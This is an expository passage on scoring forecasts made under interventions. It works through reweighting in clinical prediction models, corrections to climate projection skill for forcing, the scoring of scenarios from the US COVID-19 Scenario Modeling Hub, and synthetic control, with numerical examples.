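The documentation for *ipeval*, a software package by van Egeraat, Keogh and van Geloven, shows the same reversal on 10,000 simulated patients. The treatment lowers everyone's risk, but high-risk patients are more likely to get it. A model that ignores this forecasts a higher risk with the treatment than without, so a doctor who followed it would treat nobody. On the original records, that model had a better Brier score than a model that adjusted for the confounder (0.197 against 0.208). After reweighting, its score was worse both for treating nobody (0.208 against 0.194) and for treating everybody (0.208 against 0.196). The AUC couldn't distinguish the two models after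 reweighting, because once everyone has the same treatment, both rank patients by the same single predictor.

Many treatments start or stop during the forecast period. Keogh and Van Geloven (2024), in *Prediction Under Interventions*, worked out how to score forecasts in that case, including forecasts for a plan of never starting the drug.

1. Follow each patient for only as long as they keep to the plan. Someone who starts the drug in the third month counts until then and not afterwards.
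2. At each visit, estimate the chance that a patient with that medical history keeps to the plan, and multiply the chances so far. A patient whose chances were 0.8 and then 0.5 gets a weight of 1/0.4 = 2.5.
3. Use the weighted records to estimate the share of patients who would have the event by a given date if everyone kept to the plan. Compare it with the average forecast for all the patients, including those who didn't keep to it.
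4. Repeat the comparison within ten groups, from the lowest forecasts to the highest. For the Brier score, weight each patient's squared error by their weight at the time of the event, or at the end of the period if they had no event.

Keogh and Van Geloven tested this on simulated patients, for whom they could generate the records that would exist if everyone had kept to the plan. Reweighting gave the right scores, including low scores for deliberately spoiled models. Scoring only the patients who kept to the plan, without weights, made a correct model look no better than giving everyone the average risk. When the researchers broke one of the method's assumptions, the reweighted scores were wrong too, but they were less wrong than the unweighted scores in 58 of 64 comparisons.

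This relies on the usual assumptions of a well-defined action, overlap, a record of every confounder and a correct model of who gets treated. If the hospital in the example had not recorded severity, each patient without the drug would have had a weight of 2. The estimated rate would have been 18%, and the wrong model would have scored better. The error would not have been visible in the scores. A developer who misses the same confounder when building and scoring a model tends to get a good score, because both steps have the same bias. The weighted rate can also be noisy. Two more heart attacks among the 20 severe cases would have raised it from 30% to 35%.

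Keogh and Van Geloven applied the method to 43,190 people who joined the American waiting list for a liver transplant between 2014 and April 2019. They built models on 70% of the data and scored them on the rest. The models forecast each person's three-year risk of dying or leaving the list because their health had worsened, both if they got a transplant immediately and if they never got one.

| | No transplant | Transplant |
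|---|---|---|
| Average forecast risk | 54.1% | 11.7% |
| Observed rate (reweighted) / forecast rate | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| Chance that the patient with the earlier event had the higher forecast risk | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Improvement in Brier score over giving everyone the average risk | 67% | 12% |

Both average forecasts were close to the reweighted rates. The forecasts without a transplant distinguished well between patients, though the lowest were somewhat too low and the highest too high. The forecasts with a transplant were barely better than chance at picking which of two patients would do worse. The models could therefore be quite useful in allocating livers for identifying who is in most danger without a transplant, but of little use for identifying who would do best with one.

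Such tests are rare. Keogh and Van Geloven cite a review that found 13 studies of prediction under interventions, none of which assessed how well the predictions performed.

### Separating wrong inputs from a wrong response

A climate projection combines a forecast of the forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, with a forecast of how much the planet warms in response. The forcing depends largely on what people emit, which climate scientists can't be expected to predict. A government that wants to know what an emissions cut would achieve mainly needs the forecast of the response to be right.

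Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, collected projections published between 1970 and 2007 and compared them with what happened up to 2017 at the latest. They left the 2007 projection out of the main count because ten years were too few to judge it, which left 17. First they compared the projected rate of warming with the observed rate. Then they compared the warming per unit of forcing:

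response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in human-caused forcing)

The result is in degrees per doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, based on a forcing of about 3.7 watts per square metre for each doubling. A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% interval for the difference between them included zero.

Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations on the rate of warming. Four projected too much warming and three too little. Fourteen were consistent on the response.

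The best-known climate projection is the middle scenario (B) that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988. It overestimated warming by about 54%, but its forcing also grew 27% faster than the observed forcing. Its warming per unit of forcing was therefore only about 21% too high (1.54/1.27 ≈ 1.21), which was within the uncertainty.

The average skill of the projections was no higher on the second comparison than on the first. A skill of 1 is a perfect match, and a skill below 0 is worse than forecasting no change.

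| Projection | Skill on warming | Skill on response |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen 1988, scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Mitchell 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Hansen 1988, scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Average of all 18, including the 2007 projection | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Correcting the forcing improves the score of a projection that was wrong about emissions, but it also reveals when a projection was right by luck. Gavin Schmidt (2019) pointed out in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* that Mitchell's 1970 projection had too strong a response and too little forcing, and the two errors cancelled. Schmidt, who worked on the evaluation, also acknowledged that the correction doesn't work well for Hansen's scenario C, which assumed almost constant forcing after 2000. Temperature responds to forcing with a delay, so dividing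 temperature change by forcing change is misleading when forcing levels off.

The rise from 10 to 14 may also partly reflect a more lenient test, because estimates of past forcing are uncertain. For example, Syukuro Manabe's 1970 projection counts as consistent on its response, although its skill on that measure could be anywhere from −0.11 to 0.94.

In a guest post on the blog Climate Etc., the economist Ross McKitrick (2020) made a stronger version of this objection, arguing that the estimates of the response only look precise. Over these periods, temperature fluctuates around a trend while forcing drifts without returning to one, and regressing one kind of series on the other can produce error margins that are far too narrow. McKitrick instead regressed yearly changes in temperature on yearly changes in forcing. The models' responses still didn't differ significantly from the observed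 one. But the range for the observed response now ran from negative values to implausibly high ones, so McKitrick concluded that the records are too short to test the models in this way.

The point about precision matters, but McKitrick's alternative is a weak test. McKitrick concedes that it discards much of the information in the data. Yearly changes in temperature are mostly short-term variation such as El Niño, so the range would probably be very wide even if the models were exactly right.

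McKitrick also objected to the simpler comparison of warming rates. Mount Pinatubo's eruption cooled the planet in the early 1990s, which made the later warming look steeper. After removing the effects of volcanoes and El Niño, McKitrick put observed warming since 1988 at 0.15 degrees per decade instead of 0.20, and found the 0.28 in Hansen's scenario B significantly too high. This comparison doesn't correct for the scenario's excess forcing, so it can't show whether the model's response to forcing was wrong.

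According to McKitrick, Hausfather promised to correct some errors in the paper's description of its methods. McKitrick didn't think these errors affected any important result. Hausfather defended the paper again in 2025, in *How the DOE and EPA used and misused my research*, on the website Skeptical Science. There he objects to how a US government report used one of the paper's figures. He repeats the counts of 10 and 14 out of 17, but doesn't address the argument about the regression.

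### Choosing the scenario closest to events

In the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, teams of epidemic modellers projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths up to a year ahead. Most rounds had four scenarios that combined two pairs of assumptions, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less transmissible variant. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, scored the 14 rounds the hub published between February 2021 and November 2022.

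In 14 of the 19 pairs of scenario assumptions that could be checked, the true value fell between the two assumed values for at least most of the period. But in 7 of the 14 rounds, a variant that the scenarios hadn't allowed for became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection.

To score the projections, they dropped all weeks after such a variant reached half of infections. For each remaining week they kept only the scenario closest to events, or both if two were equally close. This left 31% of the original combinations of scenario and week. The 95% intervals of the hub's combination of the teams' projections contained the actual numbers about 79% of the time, compared with about 40% for a typical single team.

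| | Error relative to assuming no change | Error relative to forecasts made four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 0.54 | 1.48 |
| Hospital admissions | 0.61 | 1.41 |
| Deaths | 0.42 | 2.04 |

A value below 1 means that the hub did better. The last column puts the hub at a disadvantage, because forecasts made four weeks ahead could use much more recent data. But choosing the closest scenario afterwards favours the hub, since an ordinary forecaster gets only one attempt. The hub's combined projection anticipated only 24% of increases, the periods when hospitals most need a warning.

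Scoring the assumptions and the projections separately helps explain some failures. In the two rounds before the Delta wave, the assumed range for Delta's transmissibility included the true value, yet the projections missed the timing and size of the wave. Howerton and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that vaccine protection faded faster than expected.

Choosing the closest scenario doesn't completely separate the two kinds of error. Suppose a team projects 1,000 hospital admissions if 50% of people get a vaccine. Only 40% do, and there are 1,000 admissions, so the projection looks perfect. But if 50% had got the vaccine, there would have been only 800 admissions. The projection was 25% too high, and the low uptake hid the mistake. Something like this may have happened at the hub, where the projections for the closest scenarios should have scored best but did so in only 24 of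 42 comparisons.

In *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, Howerton and Lessler (2025) tested the method on simulated epidemics in 50 places. The scenarios assumed vaccination rates of 30% and 50%, and the actual rates fell in between. Scores based on the closest scenario were biased for both scenarios. Places near 30% always had slightly more vaccination than the scenario assumed, and so fewer infections, which made the projections look too high. Projections for places near 50% looked too low because vaccination there was below the assumed rate.

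Two other methods were more accurate:

- Rerun each model with the vaccination rate that each place actually had, and measure the errors. Then fit a curve for how the error changes with the rate, and read off the errors at 30% and 50%.
- Use the differences between places to estimate how many infections each would have had at 30% and 50%, and compare those estimates with the projections.

The first method matched the true spread of errors in 14 of 20 tests and the second in 10. Howerton and Lessler still prefer the second in most cases, partly because the first relies on teams rerunning their models without using anything they have learned since. But the second is itself a forecast under intervention, and it assumes that places with high and low vaccination are comparable once the scorer has adjusted for their other differences. In the simulation, the researchers gave both methods the true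 speed at which the disease spread in each place, which nobody would know in practice.

None of these methods scores the hub's estimates of an intervention's effect. The hub's projections with and without booster campaigns informed the American decision in 2022 to recommend boosters widely. The difference between the projections mattered for that decision, and it could be right even if both projections were too high. Howerton and colleagues leave the assessment of such differences to future research.

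### When only one place acts

Sometimes the action does happen, but in a single place, so there are no similar cases to reweight. If one town lowers its speed limit, anyone can count the accidents that follow. To estimate the effect, a forecaster also needs the number there would have been under the old limit:

estimated effect = observed outcome − forecast without the action

The forecast without the action is a passive forecast, because the town's records come from the years under the old limit.

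Synthetic control, a method associated with the economist Alberto Abadie, builds this forecast from other towns that didn't act. The forecaster looks for a weighted average of them that matches the town's past. In this invented example, 60% of town B plus 40% of town C matches town A in both years before the change.

| Accidents | Town A | Town B | Town C | 60% B + 40% C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before | 100 | 80 | 130 | 100 |
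| One year before | 110 | 100 | 125 | 110 |
| Year after A lowers its limit | 85 | 90 | 120 | 102 |

The estimated effect is 85 − 102 = −17 accidents. A real study would need a match over a much longer period, because a short match can easily arise by chance. The change must also not affect the other towns. If drivers avoiding town A caused 5 of the accidents in town B, the average without those accidents would be 99, and the true effect would be −14.

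Another approach, the structural time series, splits a series into parts such as a level, a trend and a seasonal pattern. The forecaster fits these parts to the records from before the action and projects them forward. Schaffe-Odeleye, Takanashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic causal inference with time series data*, note that this approach often needs related series that the action doesn't affect to give stable forecasts. They also warn that synthetic control can give biased results if the action changes how the series evolves, for example how long a temporary rise lasts, and not only its level or slope. Even then, if the forecast without the action is right in every month, the monthly gaps between that forecast and the actual series are right. The risk of bias is greatest when someone summarises those gaps as a single permanent shift and projects it forward.

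Sometimes no unaffected place exists for comparison. Cerqua, Letta and colleagues (2026), in *Public salience mobilizes nationwide responses to violence against women*, studied how Italians responded to highly publicised murders of women. The whole country heard about the murders, so they used TabPFN to forecast each monthly series, such as calls to a national helpline, from its own past and related series. Calls rose well above the forecast after the two most publicised murders by partners, but they found no evidence that murders of women increased.

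This gap is the effect of the publicity only if nobody anticipated the event, nothing else moved the series at the same time, and the old patterns would have continued without the publicity. The researchers checked how well the method forecast the months before each event, and looked at male homicides, which the publicity shouldn't affect. They also ended their main analysis of one murder after six months, before the next murder could affect the figures. They note that the ranges around their forecasts are not formal confidence intervals for the effects.

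Any error in the forecast without the action carries over in full to the estimated effect. Suppose town A would have had 94 accidents under the old limit, not 102. The forecast is 9% too high, but the true effect is −9, so the estimate of −17 is almost twice too large. Errors in the trend grow over time. If a forecaster misses a downward trend of one accident a month, the forecast is 1 too high in the first month and 12 too high in the twelfth. Over the year, these errors add up to 78 accidents wrongly credited to the new limit.

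This limits how well anyone can score a forecast of the effect itself. Suppose the council had predicted 20 fewer accidents and its critics 10 fewer. The estimate of 17 is closer to the council's prediction, but we can't use it to settle the dispute if the same method typically misses by 10 in years when nothing changed. If ten towns lowered their limits and the errors were unrelated, the average estimate would typically be off by only about 3, which would usually be accurate enough to tell the two predictions apart.
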